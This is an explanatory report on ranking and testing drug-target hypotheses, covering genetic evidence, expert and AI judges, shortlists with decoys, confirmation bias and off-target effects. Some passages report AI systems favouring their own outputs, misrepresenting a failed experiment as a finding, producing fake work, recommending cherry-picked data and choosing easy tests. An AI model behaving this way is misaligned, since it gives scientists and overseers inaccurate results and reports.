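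## Choosing which hypotheses go to the laboratory

A company can check hundreds of proposals against papers and existing data, but laboratory work on a single target takes months. It therefore usually has more surviving hypotheses than it can test and has to rank them. Human genetics has the best record as a guide, but expert opinion is more common, and some systems now use a language model's opinion instead of an expert's.

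### Evidence from human genetics

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at millions of positions where people commonly differ. A variant that is more common among the patients is associated with the disease. The comparisons amount to about a million independent tests, so the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives. Researchers therefore use 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

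People inherit genetic variants before they become ill, so the disease can't have caused the variant. This gives genetic evidence a great advantage over gene activity, which disease often changes. Linking a variant to a gene is less certain, because many associated variants lie between genes and locus-to-gene models can only estimate which gene is responsible. The responsible gene is much less in doubt in Mendelian diseases such as cystic fibrosis, where mutations in a single gene cause the illness.

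Mendelian randomisation estimates what changing a protein would do to the risk of disease. As Russell (2026), in *Target validation in the age of AI*, explains, it uses variants that alter a protein as stand-ins for a drug. Which of a parent's variants a child inherits is essentially random, so carriers and non-carriers resemble the two groups in a clinical trial. The basic calculation is a ratio:

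effect of protein on disease = effect of variant on disease / effect of variant on protein

The effects on disease are logarithms of odds ratios. Suppose each copy of a variant lowers the blood level of a protein by 0.2 standard deviations and multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95. A drug that lowered the protein by a full standard deviation would be equivalent to five copies, so it should cut the odds by about 23% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The calculation also gives the direction, which a plain association often does not.

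The estimate is wrong if the variant also affects the disease by another route, for example by changing a neighbouring gene. Russell warns that these other routes can be hard to detect. Timing is another problem, because a variant acts from conception but a drug starts after diagnosis, when lowering the protein may no longer help.

The best-known success in using genetics to choose drug targets is PCSK9. People who inherit faulty copies of this gene have low cholesterol and less heart disease, and drugs that block its protein reduce both cholesterol and heart disease. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes PCSK9 as an outlier, so its success is a poor guide to what to expect from genetic evidence.

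### How much genetic support raises the odds

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 target–disease pairs from drug development with 81,939 links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Among pairs that entered Phase 1, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as those without it.

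The ratio was 3.7 when the genetic support came from a catalogue of Mendelian diseases, and it rose with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene. In most areas of medicine, the advantage was greatest in Phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works. We should expect this pattern if genetics helps to identify correct targets.

Even with a ratio of 2.6, most drugs with genetic support fail. Suppose that 1,000 programmes enter Phase 1, 70 of them with genetic support, and that 70 of the 1,000 succeed, which is close to the real proportions. About 11 of the supported programmes would succeed (16%), as would about 59 of the other 930 (6%). A company that pursued only the supported programmes would therefore miss more than 80% of the successes.

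By the same figures, finding genetic support multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, while finding none lowers them by only about a tenth. It therefore makes more sense to use genetic evidence to adjust a hypothesis's probability than to require it. If the generator already used the genetic data to propose the target, the company should count that evidence only once.

Most of these genetic links were discovered after the drug programmes had begun, so the ratio is retrospective. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found that the advantage of Mendelian links also held when they used earlier genetic evidence to predict later success. This predictive benefit is less certain for links from association studies.

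Part of the advantage may have nothing to do with biology. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that stopped trials were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73). The shortfall was similar for trials that investigators withdrew before anyone enrolled, which can't have stopped because the drug failed in them. Companies may be more committed to projects with genetic support, or better-funded companies may choose more of these projects.

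### From associated genes to drug targets

The 2.6 figure applies to drugs that had already reached trials, and a newly proposed gene is at a much earlier stage. Minikel and colleagues illustrate the difference with type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes behind Mendelian forms of diabetes or related syndromes, four (21%) are targets of marketed diabetes drugs. Association studies had linked another 217 genes to the disease before 2020, but only one of these (less than 0.5%) became a target without also having Mendelian evidence. Of 645 genes linked since then, two (less than 0.5%) are targets.

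Those rates are low partly because companies have never tried to make drugs against most of the genes, but they are still much better than chance. Seven of the 12 targets of marketed diabetes drugs are among the associated genes, which make up less than 5% of all protein-coding genes. An associated gene was therefore about 30 times as likely as any other gene to be a target, although a ratio based on 12 targets is rough.

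Minikel and colleagues ignored the direction of the genetic effect because most of their sources don't record it. A drug that blocked a protein could therefore count as supported even if people with less of that protein had more disease. Support in the right direction may give more than a 2.6-fold advantage, but a vetter has to establish the direction separately for each target.

The ancestry of study participants also limits genetic evidence. A variant can be common in one population and nearly absent in another, and most large studies have recruited mainly people of European descent. An association found in one group may not apply to the patients a company wants to treat, and a useful association may be missing because nobody has studied the people who carry the variant.

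Genetic evidence is also less useful where inherited risk is small, as in injuries and many infections, and where a drug treats symptoms. A painkiller can help in dozens of diseases without acting on the cause of any. Minikel and colleagues found that 42 of 450 drug targets accounted for 39% of all marketed target–disease pairs, and many of those 42 are used to control pain, inflammation or mood. Targets with many uses were less likely to have genetic support. The 2.6 figure also excludes diseases with no successful genetic studies, so it can't be used to mark down a target in one of them.

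### Whether genetics penalises novel targets

Companies use generators partly to find targets that nobody has tried, and preferring targets with genetic support mostly doesn't conflict with that aim. Minikel and colleagues estimate that only 1.1% of gene–disease pairs with genetic support have ever reached a clinical trial. Recent discoveries and variants with small effects predicted success about as well as older discoveries and variants with larger effects, so companies haven't already used up the best evidence.

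Association studies also scan the whole genome, including genes that no one has studied, so they avoid much of the bias towards well-connected genes that affects knowledge graphs. That bias can return when researchers have to decide which of several neighbouring genes a variant acts on.

Favoring targets with genetic support puts some novel ones at a disadvantage. People may vary too little in a gene for a study to detect its effect, or the gene may matter only after the disease has started. Minikel and colleagues add that genetically supported targets may be harder to drug, for example because the drug would have to increase a protein's activity. A company can reserve some laboratory capacity for proposals that genetics can't assess but other evidence supports.

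### What scientists prefer

Most shortlists depend on people reading proposals. Bao, Wu and colleagues studied how scientists do this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the question each one addressed, and had 26 language models propose answers without seeing the preprints' hypotheses. The scientists who wrote each preprint then rated five of the AI's ideas for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

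Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more probable. That could be reasonable, since they had presumably chosen their own hypotheses because the evidence favoured them. But they were also more willing to adopt a similar idea than those three ratings would predict, which is harder to defend.

Willingness to adopt an idea depended much more on its probability than on its novelty. With the other ratings held constant, a one-point rise in probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.12 for novelty. The gap was wider in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. A panel that gives each proposal a single overall score will therefore tend to produce a cautious list, even if it doesn't intend to.

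Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, although they rated the quality of those ideas no lower. All the ideas came from a language model, so the survey can't show whether senior scientists would have been more willing to adopt the same ideas from a colleague.

### How well experts forecast replications

The ratings measure what scientists like, and nobody tested whether the ideas were true. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) compared 138 cancer researchers' forecasts for the first six mouse studies in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology with the actual results. Each researcher estimated the probability that a replication would find a statistically significant effect and the probability that the effect would be as large as the original.

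On average, forecasters gave the studies a 75% chance of replicating on statistical significance and a 50% chance of replicating on effect size. Results were available for five of the six studies, and none replicated on either measure.

Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.75², or 0.56, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size, so they would have done better on significance by answering 50% every time.

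Knowing the topic didn't help researchers, who did slightly worse on studies in their own area (0.61 for significance) than on others (0.52), though this difference could be chance. They were also more likely to give very high forecasts in their own area. Confident forecasters were less accurate. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how often their work is cited, did somewhat better because they were more pessimistic.

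Five failures are a small and one-sided sample. Anyone pessimistic enough would have scored well, so the study can't show whether experts can tell a good experiment from a bad one, as they must to draw up a shortlist. Two of the replications were also hard to interpret. When the project was complete, Errington and colleagues found that only 12% of positive animal effects were significant in the same direction on repetition. The clearest lesson is that experts would have been far more accurate if they had started from a figure like that and adjusted it for each study.

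The two studies suggest that a company should use specialists and outsiders differently. It needs specialists' objections, because they are the people most likely to notice that an antibody is unreliable or a mouse strain unsuitable. It should be more careful about relying on their enthusiasm for work close to their own, and should also get probability estimates from people outside the specialty.

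### Language models as judges

Replacing the panel with a language model would save a lot of time. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, so their scores did little to separate good ideas from bad ones. Encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped.

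A model can't match scientists' ratings perfectly, because scientists disagree with each other. Bao and colleagues found that reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Their model, trained on scientists' ratings, did about as well in biology, picking the idea that the scientist had rated more probable in 67% of pairs and the one rated more novel in 69%. The comparison is loose because reviewing a paper differs from rating an idea.

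A trained judge of this kind would learn the scientists' preferences along with their knowledge, including their preference for ideas like their own. Agreement with experts is therefore a limited goal. If experts overestimate how likely findings are to replicate, a model that imitates them perfectly will too.

The three models in the survey (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) are now old, and newer ones may judge ideas better, but they may still favour their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models favoured their own work no less than weaker models did, and sometimes more.

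If a company asks a model to compare the model's proposals with those of the company's biologists, the answer may be biased, and the biologists' proposals may well be better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But none of these tasks involved drug targets.

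Self-preference matters less when one model wrote every entry, since it favours them all. It should have little effect on how Co-Scientist's tournament ranked the system's own hypotheses. But it could well have influenced the separate comparison in which those hypotheses overtook the experts' best guesses, because the system judged both. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, though its rankings may not be very different. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company proposed more similar ideas than models from different companies.

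A judge can also miss errors that don't show in the text. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A judge that read only the write-up might have rated the work highly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar case in 3D design, where a judge had to open the project file to discover that the work was fake.

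Automated judges can do better on finished work with clear requirements. The Center for AI Safety cites an OpenAI grader for professional tasks, which agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. A hypothesis about a disease has no such requirements. For now, a language model is more useful for listing objections and missing evidence than for ranking the shortlist.

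### Drawing up a shortlist

Reviewers should not know where a proposal came from. Someone who isn't on the panel can remove the name of the person or system behind each proposal and rewrite it in a standard short form that gives the target, direction, disease, patients, mechanism and main evidence. This prevents loyalty to a colleague or dislike of AI from affecting the scores. It also reduces the advantage of fluent writing. Reviewers may still recognise a colleague's favourite gene, and anyone who does should say so and not score that proposal.

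Each reviewer then writes down a probability before the group discusses the proposal, because the first or most senior speaker can sway the others. The probability should refer to something the laboratory can observe, such as "switching off this gene in patients' cells will reduce the inflammatory signal by at least 30%", because a claim like "this target is promising" can never turn out to be wrong. It also helps to ask for a probability rather than whether the company should pursue the idea, since seniority affected willingness to adopt ideas in the survey but not judgements of their quality. Reviewers should see the base rate for similar proposals before estimating, and can revise their figures after the discussion as long as the originals remain on record.

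Novelty should be scored separately. Suppose a familiar target has a 20% chance of working and would provide one unit of benefit, while a novel one has a 5% chance and would provide six. The expected benefits are 0.2 and 0.3, so the novel target is the better choice if both cost the same to test. A single "quality" score would probably rank the familiar target first. Novelty has no value in itself, however, so the company should ask what a new target would offer patients that existing ones can't.

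Commercial considerations should also have a separate column. Foley & Lardner note that a team may choose a target it can protect with a patent over one that has stronger scientific support but is in a crowded field. That may be a sound business decision, but later readers of the shortlist should be able to see that patent protection was the reason.

Decoys show whether the panel can tell good proposals from bad ones. The company adds some proposals whose answers it knows, or can safely guess, and presents them in the same form as the rest. Reviewers should know that there are decoys but not which ones they are. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

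| Type of proposal | Reviewed | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Real proposals | 60 | 15 |
| Random genes | 20 | 1 |
| Targets that failed in patients | 10 | 5 |
| Targets of successful drugs | 10 | 6 |

The company also picks genes at random and has the generator write the best case it can for each. Nearly all of these hypotheses will be false, so a panel that shortlists many of them is being swayed by the writing. This panel shortlisted only one in 20, which is encouraging.

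The known failures are a harder test, because a company once found each of those targets convincing enough to run a trial. The panel accepted them almost as often as it accepted the successes. It can recognise a weak argument, but perhaps not a plausible idea that won't work in patients. Failures should count as decoys only if the drug reached its target at an adequate dose, and unpublished ones are best because reviewers are unlikely to know about them.

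Numbers this small can reveal only large problems, so the company should combine the results of several rounds. It can give the same set to a language-model judge to test directly whether the model does better than its staff. It can also include decoys in the experiments, to test the laboratory instead of the panel.

### One company's funnel

In *Rediscovery Is Not Discovery* (2026), Owkin describes how it selected bladder cancer targets using data from groups of 217 and 105 patients.

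| Stage | Targets remaining |
|---|---|
| Assessed by the AI system and staff | 314 |
| Rated as high-probability hits | 14 |
| Cleared by an expert committee for detailed review | 9 |
| Approved for validation | 6 |

As of the May 2026 account, two of the six were in active validation and chemists were looking for a drug against a third. Of the 300 targets that didn't become hits, Owkin had given 260 low priority and classed 40 as high-risk.

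Owkin tested whether its system could rediscover known cancer targets, which make up about 1% of genes. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards ranking true targets near the top of the list. This suits the task better than the ordinary AUC. If 200 true targets among 20,000 genes all ranked around 2,000th, the AUC would be about 0.9, but the top 50 would contain none of them. Owkin's system averaged a precision–recall area of 0.062 across 33 cancers, compared with 0.01 for guessing. If 0.062 were the share of known targets in the top 50, the list would contain about three.

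The system has two modes. Owkin found its new targets with the discovery mode, but the test mainly supports the benchmark mode, which ranks familiar genes such as ERBB2 highly. The discovery mode penalises genes that rank highly for every cancer, which is a reasonable way to counter the bias towards well-studied genes. But the better it counters that bias, the fewer known targets it will rediscover, so the test can't show whether its novel suggestions are any good. Scientists can also adjust how much weight the system gives to novelty and other features. They should fix those weights before they see the list, or they could keep adjusting them until a favourite gene appears.

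Owkin doesn't report how many of the 300 other targets were good, or how its committee would have treated random genes. It could have tested the committee's review by mixing 14 random genes, each with an equally polished case, into the 14 hits. Clearing nine hits and two random genes would have been good evidence that the review was useful, but if the committee had cleared eight random genes along with the nine hits, the company would have had little reason to trust the six approvals.

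## Designing follow-up experiments that can prove the hypothesis wrong

The people who test a shortlisted hypothesis usually want it to be true. They may have proposed it, argued for it in front of the panel or spent months preparing the experiment. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, run or interpret tests in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. Even honest scientists can show this bias, because laboratory work involves many small decisions and they can defend most of them either way.

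### Where bias enters an experiment

Suppose a generator proposes that blocking a certain protein will slow lung cancer. A biologist can choose from many lung cancer cell lines and will probably start with one in which the protein is very active. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, but success there is weak evidence that the drug would work on most patients' tumours. If the drug does nothing, the biologist can raise the dose, and at a high enough dose almost any drug will harm cells, whatever its intended target. The biologist can then measure growth, survival, movement and the activity of some gene, and report whichever one changed.

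Later decisions are just as flexible. If a treated mouse has a very large tumour, someone may notice that it also looked ill and exclude it, but nobody looks for reasons to exclude a treated mouse with a small tumour. The team may keep adding mice until the p-value falls below 0.05. When an experiment fails, the team suspects an old antibody or a bad batch of cells and tries again, but nobody checks the antibody after an experiment that works. This last habit is probably the hardest to break, because technical failures are common.

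These choices can produce a lot of false positives. If a team runs five independent assays (laboratory tests) of a false hypothesis and counts any result with p < 0.05 as a success, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%, not 5%. The figure is lower if the assays tend to agree with each other. Requiring all five to succeed would be too strict, because a true hypothesis with an 80% chance of passing each assay would pass all five only a third of the time. It is better to name one decisive assay in advance, or to require p < 0.01 from any single assay, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%. Repeated checking has a similar effect. A team that checks its data at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p < 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

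AI tools can quickly choose tests that are easy to pass. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test of The AI Scientist v2, an automated system for machine-learning research. The researchers had it generate 1,000 research ideas when it could see the best past scores on each benchmark, and 1,000 when it could not. When it could see the scores, it favoured benchmarks on which earlier systems had done well. The equivalent in a drug company would be choosing the mouse model in which most drugs work.

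*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some users had asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to remove a particular date.

Randomisation and blinding protect against some of this. Without random assignment, the mice with the fastest-growing tumours could end up mostly in the untreated group. Someone who knows which mice were treated may also measure their tumours as smaller than they are. Animal studies that lack these protections tend to report larger effects, though those studies may be weaker in other ways too.

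A small measurement bias can look like a drug effect. Researchers often measure a mouse's tumour through the skin with calipers and estimate its volume as 0.52 × width² × height. If someone reads every dimension 5% low in treated mice, the estimated volumes will be 14% too small, because the formula multiplies three lengths. If the readings are 10% low, the volumes will be 27% too small, an error about as large as some published drug effects.

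### Whether AI suggestions sway scientists

An AI's suggestion could add to the bias if scientists trust it too much. There is good evidence of such "automation bias" in other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels for data. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

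Experts doing familiar tasks seem less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing familiar tasks, and the studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

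There is very little direct evidence on how much AI suggestions bias scientists who test drug targets. Their expertise and their stake in the answer should help, but they may not find out for years whether a suggestion was right, so they get few chances to learn how far to trust the AI. A company could measure the bias in its own staff. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which pathologists make one estimate without AI and then another with it. The bias is how far their estimates move towards the AI's figure. For drug targets, some of the AI's suggestions should be deliberately wrong, because moving towards a correct answer is not a mistake.

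### Whether AI agents test their own ideas

AI agents increasingly plan the follow-up experiments and read the results, so their confirmation bias matters too. In a classic 1960 test of this bias, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will tend to try triples that fit that rule, such as 8, 10, 12. But the real rule was any three increasing numbers, which 8, 10, 12 also fits. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal the mistake.

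Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a similar game with many different rules. Most models proposed far more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that violated it. Models that tried to disprove their guesses more often also found the rule more often. Among the six models that reason at length before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The prompts were less reliable for the other five models, and a prompt that asked for two complementary rules at once lowered their average success rate from 19% to 13%.

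The game has limits as a model of science. Its hidden rules were mostly broad, but testing cases that fit a guess is a good strategy when the true rule is narrower than the guess. The models tested are also old. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 12 models on games about categories. Reasoning models did better, but no model came close to the best possible play.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to laboratory work, such as identifying dissolved chemicals and working out a molecule's structure, in more than 25,000 runs. In 68% of the records analysed, the agent ignored a piece of evidence it had gathered. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to examine one hypothesis in 7%. These percentages are approximate because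 a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the reasoning steps and was also one of the three models tested.

The evidence most relevant to drug targets comes from newer models. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, then edited the data to remove the evidence for the right answer or make it point to a different one. Agents using Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. When the data pointed to a different answer, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

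An agent, like a scientist, may have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. In ten tasks about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The agents then followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their accuracy on the original data barely changed. An agent that analyses an experiment on a famous cancer gene may therefore report the result expected from the literature. Replacing gene names with codes is an easy way to blind the agent to which genes it is analysing.

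Instructions can also create bias. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with different prior beliefs analyzed the same data differently and reached different results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes research agents that accepted results despite contradictory evidence, or ran fewer experiments or an easier comparison than required.

Making agents commit to their hypotheses before testing them may help. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which ran psychology experiments with human participants, had to record its hypotheses before it received any data. The results often contradicted them, which suggests that the system was not bending its analyses to fit. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that makes an agent state how probable each hypothesis is before and after testing. This shows how the agent's estimates changed, but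 not how good the tests were. If an agent's favoured hypotheses always survive, they may be good ones, or the tests may have been too weak.

### Cimetidine for lung cancer

The cimetidine study shows that even a careful follow-up can be hard to interpret. In a 2011 paper, Sirota and colleagues compared gene activity in 100 diseases with the changes in gene activity that 164 drugs cause in cells. They reasoned that a drug might treat a disease if its pattern was the opposite of the disease's. The method identified cimetidine, a heartburn and ulcer drug, as a possible treatment for lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer.

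Sirota and colleagues then implanted human lung cancer cells in mice. Tumours in mice on the highest dose grew less than those in untreated mice. The drug had no effect on a kidney cancer that the method had not matched with it.

In *Registered report*, Kandela and Zervantonakis (2015) set out how the cancer replication project would repeat the mouse experiment. The plan fixed the dose, the day of the decisive measurement and the statistical tests. It called for at least 12 mice in each main group, compared with six in the original, and for random assignment that balanced the groups by tumour size. The mice would get cimetidine, doxorubicin or a salt solution. Doxorubicin, an established cancer drug, was the positive control, meaning a treatment that should work if the experiment is sound.

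Kandela, Aird and Iorns (2017), in *Replication Study*, reported the results:

| Lung tumours in mice | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by day 11, salt solution | about 3.3-fold | 3.29-fold |
| Growth by day 11, cimetidine | about 2.3-fold | 2.37-fold |
| Growth by day 11, doxorubicin | about 2.0-fold | 1.87-fold |
| Effect of cimetidine, in standard deviations | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Effect of doxorubicin, in standard deviations | 3.00 | 1.26 |

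The averages are almost identical, but the replication did not reach its threshold for statistical significance. Kandela and colleagues had planned three comparisons, so each needed a p-value below 0.0167 (0.05 / 3). The p-value for cimetidine was 0.035, or 0.105 after correction. Doxorubicin's effect was not significant either, with a corrected p-value of 0.098. When they pooled the original and replication data, as planned, both drugs had significant effects (p = 0.0043 for cimetidine).

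This failure is ambiguous. The effect, measured in standard deviations, shrank mainly because tumours varied more. In the untreated mice, the spread relative to the average was twice as large as in the original study. The project had chosen the number of mice to detect the original, larger effect. If the true effect is 0.93 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would pass the corrected threshold only about 45% of the time.

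Doxorubicin, an established cancer drug, also missed the threshold, but only four mice received it, so the experiment was probably too weak to show whether cimetidine works. A rough estimate from the margin of error is that the replication's result is about 13 times as likely if cimetidine has a true effect of one standard deviation as if it has no effect. A replication described as a failure can therefore support the hypothesis.

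But the result isn't a confirmation either, because the drug failed the test that the plan had set. The pooled figure includes the original study, which the project selected partly because it had reported a striking positive result, so any exaggeration in that study also inflates the pooled figure. Nobody was blinded, and caliper readings 10% too low in the treated mice would produce the whole 28% difference in volume. There is no sign that anyone misread the calipers, but Kandela and colleagues also removed and weighed the tumours, which leaves less room for judgement, and found no effect of cimetidine. On average, the lung tumours of treated mice were slightly heavier than those of untreated mice.

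The evidence that cimetidine acts specifically on lung cancer is also weak. A significant effect in one cancer and a nonsignificant one in another doesn't prove the effects differ, and the direct test of the difference just missed significance (p = 0.054). Dang (2017), in *Mixed outcomes for computational predictions*, adds that the original effect was moderate and reached significance only at the last time point.

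The experiment is even weaker evidence about the computational method, because it involved only one drug and one line of lung cancer cells, as Kandela and Zervantonakis point out. To test the method, researchers would need to try many of its predictions, along with drugs that it ranked low. The idea wasn't entirely new either, since doctors had been writing about cimetidine and tumours since at least 1979. Pantziarka, Bouche and colleagues (2014), in *Repurposing drugs in oncology (ReDO)*, reviewed a broad range of laboratory and clinical studies of the drug in cancer. One proposed mechanism is that cimetidine stimulates the immune system, which this experiment couldn't have detected because the mice had severe immune deficiency.

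A company with these results would have to decide whether to continue, and the plan would be of little help because it defined statistical significance but not the smallest effect that would make cimetidine worth developing. If the company had decided in advance that cimetidine had to halve the tumours' growth rate, it could reasonably have stopped. If a 20% reduction was enough, it should have run a larger, blinded experiment.

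### A drug can work through the wrong target

Even when a drug has a convincing effect in mice or cells, that effect may come from a protein other than the stated target. If so, chemists who make the drug more selective for the stated target could remove the action that helps.

In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) investigated MELK, an enzyme that is more abundant in many tumours than in normal tissue. More than a dozen papers had reported that cancer cells need MELK to grow, and a drug against it, OTS167, was in four clinical trials. A knowledge graph built from these papers would have contained plenty of support for MELK as a drug target.

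The earlier papers had mostly used RNA interference, which reduces the amount of a protein but often affects other genes too, or drugs that may hit other proteins. Lin and colleagues used CRISPR to cut the MELK gene itself, and cancer cells without working MELK grew normally. To check that the method could detect an essential gene, they also cut two genes that cells need to copy their DNA. As a negative control, they cut a harmless stretch of DNA. Over several rounds of growth in seven breast cancer lines, cells with cuts in the essential genes became 5 to 100 times rarer. Cells with cuts in MELK never became more than 2.5 times rarer, much like those with harmless cuts.

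OTS167 still stopped the growth of cells without MELK, at almost the same concentration as before. The drug worked, but not through MELK.

This turned out to be a common problem. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) applied the same approach to cancer drugs and targets at various stages of clinical testing. The news site MDedge reports that all ten drugs still killed cells that lacked the supposed target. Lin and colleagues then looked for the real target of one of them, OTS964, which its developers had designed to block the enzyme PBK.

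| Test | Result expected if the stated target is right | What Lin and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the target's gene | Cancer cells grow more slowly | Melanoma cells doubled in 16.8 hours without MELK and 16.9 hours with it |
| Give the drug to cells without the target | The drug loses its effect | OTS167 halved growth at about 11 nM without MELK and 10 nM with it |
| Grow cells that resist the drug and look for shared mutations | The mutations are in the target's gene | Every line resistant to OTS964 had a mutation in CDK11, a different enzyme |
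| Put such a mutation into fresh cells | The cells become resistant | CDK11 mutations made fresh cells resistant to OTS964 |

The last two tests are especially useful because they can identify the right target as well as rule out a wrong one. *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* (Julian, Crozier and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, followed up with binding tests across many enzymes of the same family. At a concentration that blocked most CDK11, OTS964 had no significant effect on any other enzyme measured.

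Another good check is to test a second, chemically unrelated drug against the same target. The two drugs are unlikely to share the same accidental targets, so an effect that both produce probably comes from the intended one. The opposite check uses a close chemical relative of the drug that doesn't act on the target and so shouldn't produce the effect. *Histamine receptor antagonism and anti-tumour activity*, an early paper on drugs like cimetidine, reports that drugs that blocked the histamine receptor strengthened the effect of a cancer drug, while similar molecules that didn't block the receptor had no such effect.

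Genetic tests can also mislead. People have two nearly identical CDK11 genes, and Julian and colleagues found that cancer cells can generally survive with either one, so disabling only one would have made CDK11 look unimportant. Removing a protein completely is also different from blocking it for a few hours a day. Lin and colleagues worked with well-established cell lines, so their tests could miss a target that matters only in a living tumour, for instance by helping it escape the immune system.

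A correctly identified target can still be a poor one for a drug. Julian and colleagues developed a more practical CDK11 inhibitor, MEL-495R, and engineered mice to separate the harm of blocking CDK11 from the harm of hitting other proteins. They found that blocking CDK11 was itself widely toxic. Chemists can often remove side effects caused by hitting other proteins, but this harm comes from the drug's intended action, and the gap between a helpful dose and a harmful one is narrow.

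### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's and Robin's proposals

Experiments on AI-generated proposals have so far tested effects more than targets. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for an existing drug that would stop acute myeloid leukaemia cells growing, particularly the MOLM13 cell line, and for concentrations to test. Its suggestions included drugs with some earlier laboratory support, such as binimetinib and pacritinib, and others new for this disease, such as KIRA6 and leflunomide. Scientists chose which drugs to test, and some of these inhibited several leukaemia cell lines at concentrations that patients could plausibly reach.

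This is a useful result, but the test was easy to pass. The request named the measurement and a cell line, so the system could look for drugs likely to do well on that test. Many drugs slow leukaemia cells in a dish. Binimetinib had already done little on its own for people with relapsed disease, so success in cell lines is a poor guide to success in patients. It also matters whether the drugs spare healthy blood cells and whether they act through the proposed target. Researchers could check the target by repeating the experiment in leukaemia cells that lack it, as Lin and colleagues did.

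The scientists' choice of drugs makes it hard to tell how much Co-Scientist contributed. If specialists pick the few most promising drugs from a long list, a good hit rate may reflect their judgement. A fairer test would mix those few with drugs that Co-Scientist ranked low, drugs that specialists suggested without it, and randomly chosen approved drugs. The laboratory would then test them all under code numbers.

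Co-Scientist proposed three epigenetic targets for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). Epigenetic targets are proteins that influence which genes are active without changing the DNA. Gottweis and colleagues report that drugs against these targets reduced scarring in organoids, which are small, lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. The comparisons included untreated organoids, a substance that causes scarring and a known inhibitor of scarring. These controls show that the experiment can detect both harm and benefit.

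The liver cells also regenerated, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the drugs were just poisoning the tissue. But epigenetic drugs change the activity of many genes at once, so it's hard to tell which change reduced the scarring. Organoids also can't show whether a drug would reverse scars that have built up over decades, or whether patients could tolerate it for long enough.

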